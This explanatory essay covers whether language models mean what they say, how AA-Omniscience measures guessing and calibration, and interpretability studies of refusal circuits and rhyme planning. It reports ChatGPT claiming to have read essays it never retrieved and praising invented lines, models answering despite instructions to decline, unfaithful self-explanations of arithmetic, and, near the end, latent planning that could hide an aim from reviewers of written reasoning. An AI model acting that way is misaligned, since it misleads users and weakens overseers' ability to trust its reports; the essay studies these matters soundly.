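Some of their opponents think words can keep their meaning even when the speaker contributes little to it. In an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano before, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him. She can do this because she got the name from people who use it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model gets its words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't using it to refer to the emperor, so a speaker must at least intend to keep the old reference.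 Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some minimal intention may be necessary, but they see no clear argument that models lack it.

Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful copies of a book. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves the text, while a model preserves only statistics. Suppose that a community wrote exactly the same texts as English speakers but meant something different by them. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English texts. They argue that the model's outputs therefore do not depend on meaning. However, this is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that a word's meaning depends on the community it comes from. On that view, the same output would mean one thing in our community and another in theirs.

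Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that critics have applied the wrong test. A theory of how thoughts get their content may exclude language models, but words get their meaning from a language that already exists, and a model can use that language meaningfully even if it has no thoughts. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* offers a different reply, which still requires intentions but looks for them in the people who designed the system.

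In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) hold that language needs little to be meaningful. They base meaning on social conventions and the mechanical side of producing language, and they note that people's words can also differ from what they have in mind. They don't ascribe a mind or intentions to chatbots. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It replied that it was reading every word, although it had not retrieved the essays, and it praised lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that anyone who calls those replies false accepts that they mean something.

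Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have an answer to this. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, people would read it as one while knowing that it meant nothing. They call this "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. A reader who can pretend that ChatGPT's reply is English can also pretend that it is false, so the example does not refute their view. But the comparison with the ant is weak, because the trail looks like English by accident, whereas a chatbot produces text that looks like English because it was trained on text that people wrote.

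### What evidence could settle

Suppose researchers ran all these tests on a language model for the sentence about the Earth. (Outsiders could not run the internal ones on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not release its weights with the model.) The tests would show whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, whether the model contradicts itself, whether one internal state underlies its answers about horizons and eclipses, and whether changing that state changes those answers. People who disagree about these facts can expect to agree eventually.

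They could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model knows that the Earth is round. Someone who follows Austin would probably say that good answers are enough, and would forgive an occasional slip like the one about eggs. By Sartwell's definition, taken literally, neither the model nor anyone else knows it. A follower of Zagzebski would ask whether training can give a model the aim of truth, which depends partly on what training does and partly on what an aim is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not be persuaded by more correct answers, because on their view a model without intentions has not answered the question at all.

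## Models that guess: do they know what they do not know?

Language models can decline to answer a question instead of guessing, but some rarely do. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), an October report by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave a wrong answer to 50% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

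A high figure could mean that a model cannot tell which answers it knows, or that it can tell and answers anyway.

### What the figure measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test. The questions have short, exact answers and cover fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search engine or other tools, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A second model grades the responses, marking "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. A response that the model would have to check a table counts as declining.

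The company calls its figure the hallucination rate and calculates it like this:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the 59% is a share of only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly. If it answered two-thirds of the questions correctly, for example, it would give wrong answers to 59% of the remaining third, or about 20% of all questions.

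The company also publishes each model's accuracy or its net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. The other numbers in this table are calculated from those figures. The results for Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
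| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

Among these four models, the ones that answer more questions correctly also guess more, but this is not a general rule. In the original version of the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

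A low rate doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows, either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues calculated that its net score would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The test also doesn't show how many of the declined questions a model would have answered correctly.

The rate can change a lot while knowledge stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures are not comparable with the ones in the table because the company has since replaced some of the questions. On the current questions, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Guessing therefore seems to depend at least partly on how developers train a model to respond when it is unsure, not only on how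 much it knows.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 70% confidence and 50 with 90% confidence. If it gets 35 of the less confident answers and 45 of the more confident ones right, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gets only 25 and 35 right, it is overconfident.

To decline the questions it would get wrong, a model needs higher confidence in its correct answers than in its mistakes. Calibration alone does not ensure this. The calibrated model in this example got 80 of the 100 questions right, so it would also have been calibrated if its confidence had been 80% every time. But its confidence could not then have been used to pick out the 20 wrong answers.

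A model also has to express its confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated internally and still write "The answer is X" every time. Its users then couldn't tell which answers it was sure of.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, provided the best-known early evidence that models have this kind of information. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that their larger models gave to the options were well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. The researchers also had a model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true. The probability the model gave to "True" was a useful guide to whether the answer was right, and a better one when the researchers first showed the model several other answers it had written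 to the same question.

They then trained a model to estimate, from the question alone, whether it would get the answer right. This worked well on the kinds of question it had trained on. On new kinds, it still distinguished easier questions from harder ones to some extent, but was less well calibrated. The estimate also rose when the researchers added a document containing the answer to the prompt. This suggests that the model was not just recognising hard questions, since the question itself had not changed.

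Later work has made this picture less favourable, partly because it found that further training can make a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice test was very well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after the later stages of training. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a model trained on human feedback, but they largely corrected it by raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities. That model was overconfident, but its probabilities still indicated which answers were more likely to be right.

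Miao Xiong and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) that when models were asked how sure they were, they mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, even when they were often wrong. Freedman and Toni found that the stated numbers can also contradict one another. For example, a model might put the chance that a claim is true at 70% and the chance that it is false at 50%. So the probabilities a model computes can contain information about what it does not know that its written statements misreport.

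### Why guessing pays

If an exam gives zero marks for both blank and wrong answers, students should answer every question, even if they have to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that language models are always in this position. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

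Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses *k* marks and declining to answer earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) marks on average, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The table shows the average result of answering at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | One-mark penalty | Three-mark penalty |
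|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer loses none, a model raises its expected score by guessing even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses three marks, a guess with a 50% chance loses one mark on average, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The net score in AA-Omniscience is equivalent to a one-mark penalty, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

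OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

Penalties for wrong answers can also reverse the order of the models in AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 10 percentage points more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 points more wrong. It comes out ahead only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. That may be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but it is unlikely for a nurse looking up a dose. If the harm is more than about four times the benefit, Gemini 4 Argon also beats Carbon,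 despite getting fewer questions right.

Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation of why models produce falsehoods in the first place. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned one cannot work it out. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. The scoring argument is meant to explain why later training does not get models to say "I don't know" instead.

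They propose that ordinary tests should state a penalty in their instructions, for example that a mistake loses three marks. They think adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while all the others still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, has moved partly in this direction. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its overall ranking of models now counts the hallucination rate as well as accuracy, though the two together make up only 15% of the total and the hallucination rate only 5%.

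This argument concerns developers' incentives and does not show how much of the guessing those incentives cause. Reinforcement learning can also encourage guessing directly if it rewards correct answers and treats mistakes and refusals alike. DeVilling instead blames human raters, who tend to prefer a confident, complete response to a hedged one. But he goes too far in concluding that this kind of training does not favour true answers. Raters and automatic graders can often recognise a wrong answer, and a hallucination rate of 4% would be hard to explain if training did not discourage wrong answers.

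### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Incentives explain why a model might learn to guess, but not what happens inside it when it does. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, for their paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model from units called features, each of which responds to something people can often recognise, such as a particular name. They traced which features strengthened or suppressed others, then checked the result by changing activity inside the original model.

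Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered basketball. When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it answered that it could not find a record of such a person. In both cases, a group of features that make the model more likely to decline was active by default. "Michael Jordan" also activated features that respond to familiar people and things, and these suppressed the default features, so the model answered. "Michael Batkin" did not activate the familiarity features, so the default features stayed active and the model declined.

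The interventions support this account. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it declined to answer.

The same mechanism can explain some ordinary mistakes. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and to answer "Unknown" if it was unsure, it named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study. Lindsey and colleagues think that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. The signal therefore tracks whether the model recognises the name, which usually but not always means that it knows the answer.

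People make similar mistakes. The psychologists Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had participants practise arithmetic problems, then showed them new ones with the same numbers but a different operation. When participants had to decide quickly, they often thought they already knew the answer because the numbers looked familiar.

It is not clear how far the finding extends. The researchers studied one model, now old, and wrote that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. GPT-6.2 Astra may guess for other reasons. For example, it may have a good signal of its own ignorance but answer even when its confidence is low.

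### When a model explains its own arithmetic

The same study gives a reason to distrust a model's own explanation of why it guessed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the size of the total, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

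The school method would add these numbers correctly, but the network used a different one. Its explanation probably did not match its calculation because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Pretraining rewarded it for producing correct sums by any method that worked, and for reproducing explanations of addition that people had written. Nothing in training compared its explanations with its calculations. This fits the earlier evidence that models often misname the attribute that drove their choice between two drugs.

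There is more reason to trust a model's reports about whether its answer is right. Developers can check these reports against the facts and train the model to make them more accurately. A person can also judge well whether she remembers a phone number without knowing how her memory works. So the arithmetic example casts doubt on a model's explanation of why it was unsure, but much less on its report that it was unsure.

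A model's admissions of error need checking as well. In an exchange from 2024 that DeVilling reproduces, a model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it apologised and agreed. The model may have known all along that it could not tell the time, or it may only tend to give way when users challenge it, in which case it would also apologise for correct answers. To test whether a model apologises more for wrong answers than for right ones, researchers would have to challenge both equally and compare how often it withdraws each kind.

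### Does an ignored signal count as knowing?

If a probe can predict a model's mistakes from a signal that the model itself does not use, the researchers know when the model is likely to be wrong, but there is little reason to say that the model knows. Similarly, a thermometer can show that a patient has a fever before the patient notices.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is different, because its signal affects whether it answers. When it declines to name Michael Batkin's sport, a state inside the model tracks that the name is unfamiliar and helps cause the refusal. In this modest but real sense, the model knows that it does not know. Its error about Karpathy came from a wrong signal rather than an ignored warning, similar to the error of the people who thought they knew the answers to new sums.

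The hardest case is a model with an accurate signal that it could use but often does not. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a student may know that she is guessing, so her guesses do not show that she is unaware of her ignorance. But AA-Omniscience instructs models to decline unless they are confident. If a student guessed despite that instruction, her answer sheet would not show whether she was unaware that she was guessing or was disregarding the instruction.

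Changing the penalty for wrong answers could show whether a model that guesses has no signal of its own ignorance, or has one and guesses anyway. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right when it must answer all of them. Researchers then announce a three-mark penalty for each wrong answer, and the model declines 40 questions. If it chose those 40 at random, about 36 of its 60 answers would be right, which is still 60%. If it had a perfect signal of its own ignorance, all 60 would be right. The further the result is above 60%, the better the signal. If the model guessed freely before the announcement, the signal was available to it then too.

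The published AA-Omniscience results don't show whether a model that guesses wrongly is unable to tell which of its answers are doubtful, or can tell but answers anyway. Leaving out partly correct answers, Gemini 4 Carbon is right about 93% of the time when it answers, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 76% of the time. Carbon may be better at telling which of its answers are likely to be right, or it may only require more confidence before it answers. If Fable 5.1 could also reach 93% by declining the questions it was least sure of, then it can identify doubtful answers well enough but gives too many of them.

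## The rhyming couplet: does a model plan the end of a line before writing it?

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing a sensible sentence word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led there. Either method could produce this line, so the poem doesn't show which one the model used.

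Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model planned its rhymes. The researchers had set out to show that it did not. They expected it to improvise, which may seem the obvious guess for a system that outputs one token at a time.

### The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The evidence comes from the study by Lindsey and colleagues that also examined why the model declined to name Michael Batkin's sport. The researchers started from the word "rabbit" at the end of the line and traced back to find which features had contributed to it.

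Several important features were active at the line break, which the model processes as a token like any other, before it had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" had activated features for rhyming sounds, and these had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped cause the model to output "rabbit".

The researchers then changed the activity at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended its line with "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating "green" at different tokens, one at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

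Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed earlier words in the line as well as the last one. The original line contains the comparison "like a starving rabbit", and the features had helped to produce "like". With them suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which makes no comparison.

In another test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" activated, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One line the researchers list as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" features may stand for the animal as well as the word.

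The 70% measures how reliably the researchers could impose an ending, not how often the model plans one by itself. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or their method may have missed the plan.

### Forward planning, backward planning and probes

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built a definition on this example. (Ameisen had also worked on the Anthropic study.) Latent planning is planning inside a model's internal activity, without a written plan, and they require it to have two parts:

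- **Forward planning:** an internal state causes the model to output a particular word or idea more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the same state also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already have an internal state for "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and erasing that state may stop it from outputting "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the state for "Austin" to help produce "is", but it probably doesn't, because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was. In the couplet, the "rabbit" features helped produce both "like" and "rabbit", so Claude 3.5 Haiku planned both forward and backward.

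A probe cannot show either kind of planning by itself. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict from the model's activity at "4" that "12" will come later, but the model only has to add two each time. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. The activity at a line break in a poem may contain the sound of the line's last word only because the network copies information from nearby tokens. Showing forward planning therefore requires an intervention, and showing backward planning also requires examining the words in between.

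### "An" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen tested for the shortest possible plan, one that looks a single word ahead. They used five models from the Qwen-3 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next word was "a" or "an". The right choice depends on a noun that the model has not written yet.

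All five models output "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, but the two smallest did so by always choosing "a". Only the largest also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an" in cases they had got right. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and a model needs to anticipate the noun only to choose "an".

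Hanna and Ameisen tried to rule out less interesting explanations. For example, the features for "accountant" might directly raise the probability of "an" because the two are closely associated. When they froze all the other features, so that only this direct influence remained, the effect was much weaker. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through other features that help to select the article.

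The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is harder to believe of a second task, in which the model continued "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". It had to work out the number before it could choose between "is" and "are". Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the right verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

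### Couplets in models that outsiders can examine

Only Anthropic can examine Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models whose weights are public, with varying results.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but its method was close to improvisation, as it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line ending became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound to rhyme with.

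The researchers then suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The largest model used the new rhyme in about 40% of its lines. This is a large effect, since the model normally rhymes only 60% of the time, and the researchers count it as forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines that the model had written with and without the change, and removed the last word of each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished both versions. If the model had written the altered lines to lead up to that rhyme, they should have been easier to finish with it, but the model did equally well with both. The exceptions were short phrases, as in a small minority of couplets where a feature for "night" was active early enough to help produce "in the night".

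*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes and interventions directly. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the second rhyming word from a model's activity at the line break. This worked for the largest models they tested in three families: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Google's Gemma-3-27B (32B means 32 billion weights). The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

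They then tested whether the models used this information by copying activity from one poem to another, a method called activation patching. For example, they ran a model on a line that ended "a sudden sense of fear", copied its activity at the line break, and inserted it while the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended "a sudden sense of fright". If the activity at the line break controls the rhyme, the second line should now rhyme with "fear".

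In Gemma-3-27B, the transplant at the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of outputs at the most effective layer. This rate comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 outputs each, and varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the 95% interval is wide (48–78%). In every other model, the transplant at the line break had almost no effect, but in most of them, transplanting the activity at the rhyming word ("fear" for "fright") worked. So the probes had found information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B that those models did not appear to use.

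In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer of the rhyme to five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Patching only the route through those five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of outputs. They caution that a transplanted state may influence the output even if the model would not normally use it there.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached the most positive conclusion, that implicit planning (which Hanna and Ameisen call latent) is universal. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they averaged a model's activity over 85 lines that ended in that sound. To steer the model from one rhyme to another, they added the difference between the two averages to its activity at a single token.

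Gemma2 9B, for instance, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Adding the pattern at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, though less well in those that rarely rhymed anyway. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This agrees with what Ma and Rui found in Gemma3 27B.

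To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second line of a couplet, deleted its last word and gave it to the model without the first line. The model had no rhyme to match, so only the remaining words could guide it. All 23 models still produced the original rhyming sound more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the model also tended to end it with the sound that the researchers had steered towards.

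Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart" made the model use "an" less and "a" more before the noun. Shifting toward the right article is a weaker requirement than choosing it, which may be why models that would fail Hanna and Ameisen's test can pass this one.

### The smallest models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their paper, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), counts a model as planning only if a feature represents a word that the model has not yet written, and suppressing that feature changes the next token, changes at least one token after that and removes the planned word. No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output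 only when the model was about to write "habit", so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote computer code. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. Programmers number such items from zero, so the finished code contained a "1". The model wrote a comma after the name of the list, which left room for a sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed a feature that pointed to the later "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. The researchers got a clear result on 24 of 60 tasks. The model planned in 13 of them and improvised in 11.

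Éric Jacopin's work shows how much can depend on where researchers intervene. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), he first reported that he had replicated Anthropic's finding in two small models, because a change at one particular token could redirect the rhyme. A correction in July 2026 explained that this token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and not the line break. An effect there would be expected even if the model were improvising.

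*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) then tested the line break more thoroughly in four small models, the largest with 2.6 billion weights. Jacopin activated a feature for a new word, such as "around", at the line break and let the model write the whole next line. In one set of runs, 703 of 720 lines began with the new word, but the rhyme at the end did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the rhyme the prompt called for. Transplanting all the activity at the line break from another poem produced that poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the transplant.

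He calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation of the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is probably a much larger model. These models may be too small to plan a rhyme.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows where each group could change the rhyme, and whether it found that the preceding words led up to it.

| Study | Models | Where a change altered the rhyme | Backward planning in couplets |
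|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the examples they traced |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, up to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Little, mainly in short phrases |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70B | Rhyming word in most; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | Last word in all; line break mainly in two Gemma models | Yes, above chance in all |
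| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Just before the final word | No |
| Jacopin | Four models, up to 2.6B | Just before the final word | No sign of a plan at the line break |

Much of the disagreement is about which position in the text can provide evidence of planning. Changing a model's activity at the last word of the first line is a little like giving it a different first line. A model that improvises also has to use that word eventually, so if the change alters the rhyme, the model could be either planning or improvising. Altering the rhyme through a change at the line break is better evidence of planning, because it shows that the model has carried information forward before starting the new line. But that information may be only a sound. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for particular words, which is closer to having chosen an ending.

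The tests for backward planning also measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight tendency of the remaining words to suggest a rhyme could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, and these strong influences could hide a slight tendency. The words in between may therefore favour the rhyme a little, as Maar and colleagues found, without making the difference that Hanna and Ameisen were looking for.

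Even the positive result has another possible explanation. Lines ending in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, the moon or the sun. A second line on the same subject tends to suggest "light" or "bright" even if the model never planned a rhyme. Steering may not remove this problem, because a pattern averaged over lines ending in "-ight" can carry their subject matter as well as their sound. The change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" is harder to explain this way, but that is only one example.

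Some of the differences probably come from the models themselves. Ma and Rui used the same method on all their models and found a clear effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B but none in Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size. Size alone therefore cannot explain which models use the line break, and nobody has shown what does.

### How training on the next word can produce a plan

Predicting the next word well can require information about later ones. This weakens a common argument against planning, which is that these models learned only to predict the next word. Suppose that people who write "Someone who handles financial records is" continue with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "a treasurer" 10%. The best prediction then gives "an" a probability of 70%, and a model can get this right only by taking the likely nouns into account. Similarly, poets often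 choose the middle of a line to suit its ending, so a model that anticipates the ending can predict the middle better.

The way training adjusts a model also encourages preparation. Training tries to reduce the model's total error over a passage, which is the sum of its errors at each token:

total error = error at token 1 + error at token 2 + … + error at token *n*

When the network processes a token, it can use what it computed at earlier ones. The computation at the line break therefore affects the prediction error on every later word, including the rhyme. Training adjusts that computation to reduce all these errors together, so it can reinforce a computation that doesn't help predict the next word but does help seven words later.

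Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much preparing for later tokens matters. They trained some models in the ordinary way and others "myopically", so that training adjusted the computation at each token only to improve the prediction made at that token. On an artificial number task that required preparation, the ordinary models made very small errors, while the myopic ones did little better than a model that always answered zero.

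On ordinary text the difference was small. GPT-2, a small, early language model, typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% after ordinary training and 3.3% after myopic training. (These figures are converted from the researchers' reported error scores.) A version that could not use its computations at earlier tokens gave it only about 0.5%. So earlier computations were very useful to GPT-2, but mostly because what helped with one word happened to help with later ones too. The researchers call this leaving breadcrumbs, as opposed to deliberate preparation. Preparation was more important in larger models, which had up to 2.8 billion weights.

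The task matters too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how closely a model's activity before it begins to answer is related to its activity at later tokens. For text that followed an artificial grammar, the early activity was related mainly to activity at the next few tokens. When the model had to find a path, the relationship extended much further, even in models trained only to predict the next token. These findings are correlations, so by Hanna and Ameisen's standard they do not establish planning.

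Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning is rare in the models they studied. During pretraining, the model always continues from text that a person wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, a model usually continues from its own output, including any mistakes, which may encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues did find stronger signs of planning in models that had been trained further after pretraining. Nainani and colleagues found that such training improved planning already present in the base model.

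A model can plan ahead and still output the most likely word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the line about the rabbit, the researchers had set it to take the most likely token at every step. "Like" was the most likely word at its point in the line partly because the features for "rabbit" were already active.

### What a planned rhyme says about goals

Anthropic describes the result as powerful evidence that models may think much further ahead than one word. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku supports this for the length of a line of verse, but we can learn very little from it about whether a model pursues goals in the usual sense.

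The goal of rhyming came from the prompt, and the planned word was seven words away. Someone who pursues a goal also keeps it when circumstances change and tries another way when the first one fails. The experiments with "green" did not test whether the model would do this, because they replaced the original ending instead of obstructing it.

Jacopin's results come closer to such a test, and they show that it could be misleading. His small models often still reached the right rhyme after he had forced them to begin the second line with an unsuitable word. He found no plan at the line break in these models, though a person who did the same might well have had the rhyme in mind all along. The models could have recovered the rhyme when they needed it from the first line, which was still in their input.

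Conversely, an agent that works on a task for hours may pursue a goal without much latent planning, because it can write its plan down and reread it.

Latent planning matters for safety because developers often rely on a model's written reasoning to see what it is about to do. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model with strong latent planning could work towards a hidden aim without writing anything suspicious. They observed little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models, although the ability grew with size. All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. To show that a model has a hidden aim, researchers would at least need to find an internal state that lasts through many different outputs and show that altering it changes them all. The "rabbit" features were active at a single line break and affected one line.

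## Agents given days to answer a research question: do they plan?

Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme in its internal activity, without writing the plan down. An agent that works for hours or days can keep its plan as text. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website loads slowly. The model writes a list of steps, such as measuring the loading time, testing the database and testing the images. The harness saves the list to a file, runs the first test the model requests and adds the result to the model's input. If the database responds quickly, the model marks that step as done and moves on to the images. If the images load quickly too, the model has to add a new step to the list.

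The file is important because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. During a long task, the harness may replace older text with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, that instruction stops affecting the model's choices until the model rereads it elsewhere.

An agent that writes a list of steps has a plan only if the list affects what it does later. A model may write a list because lists often follow requests like the one it was given, then act as it would have without the list.

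### What a plan has to do

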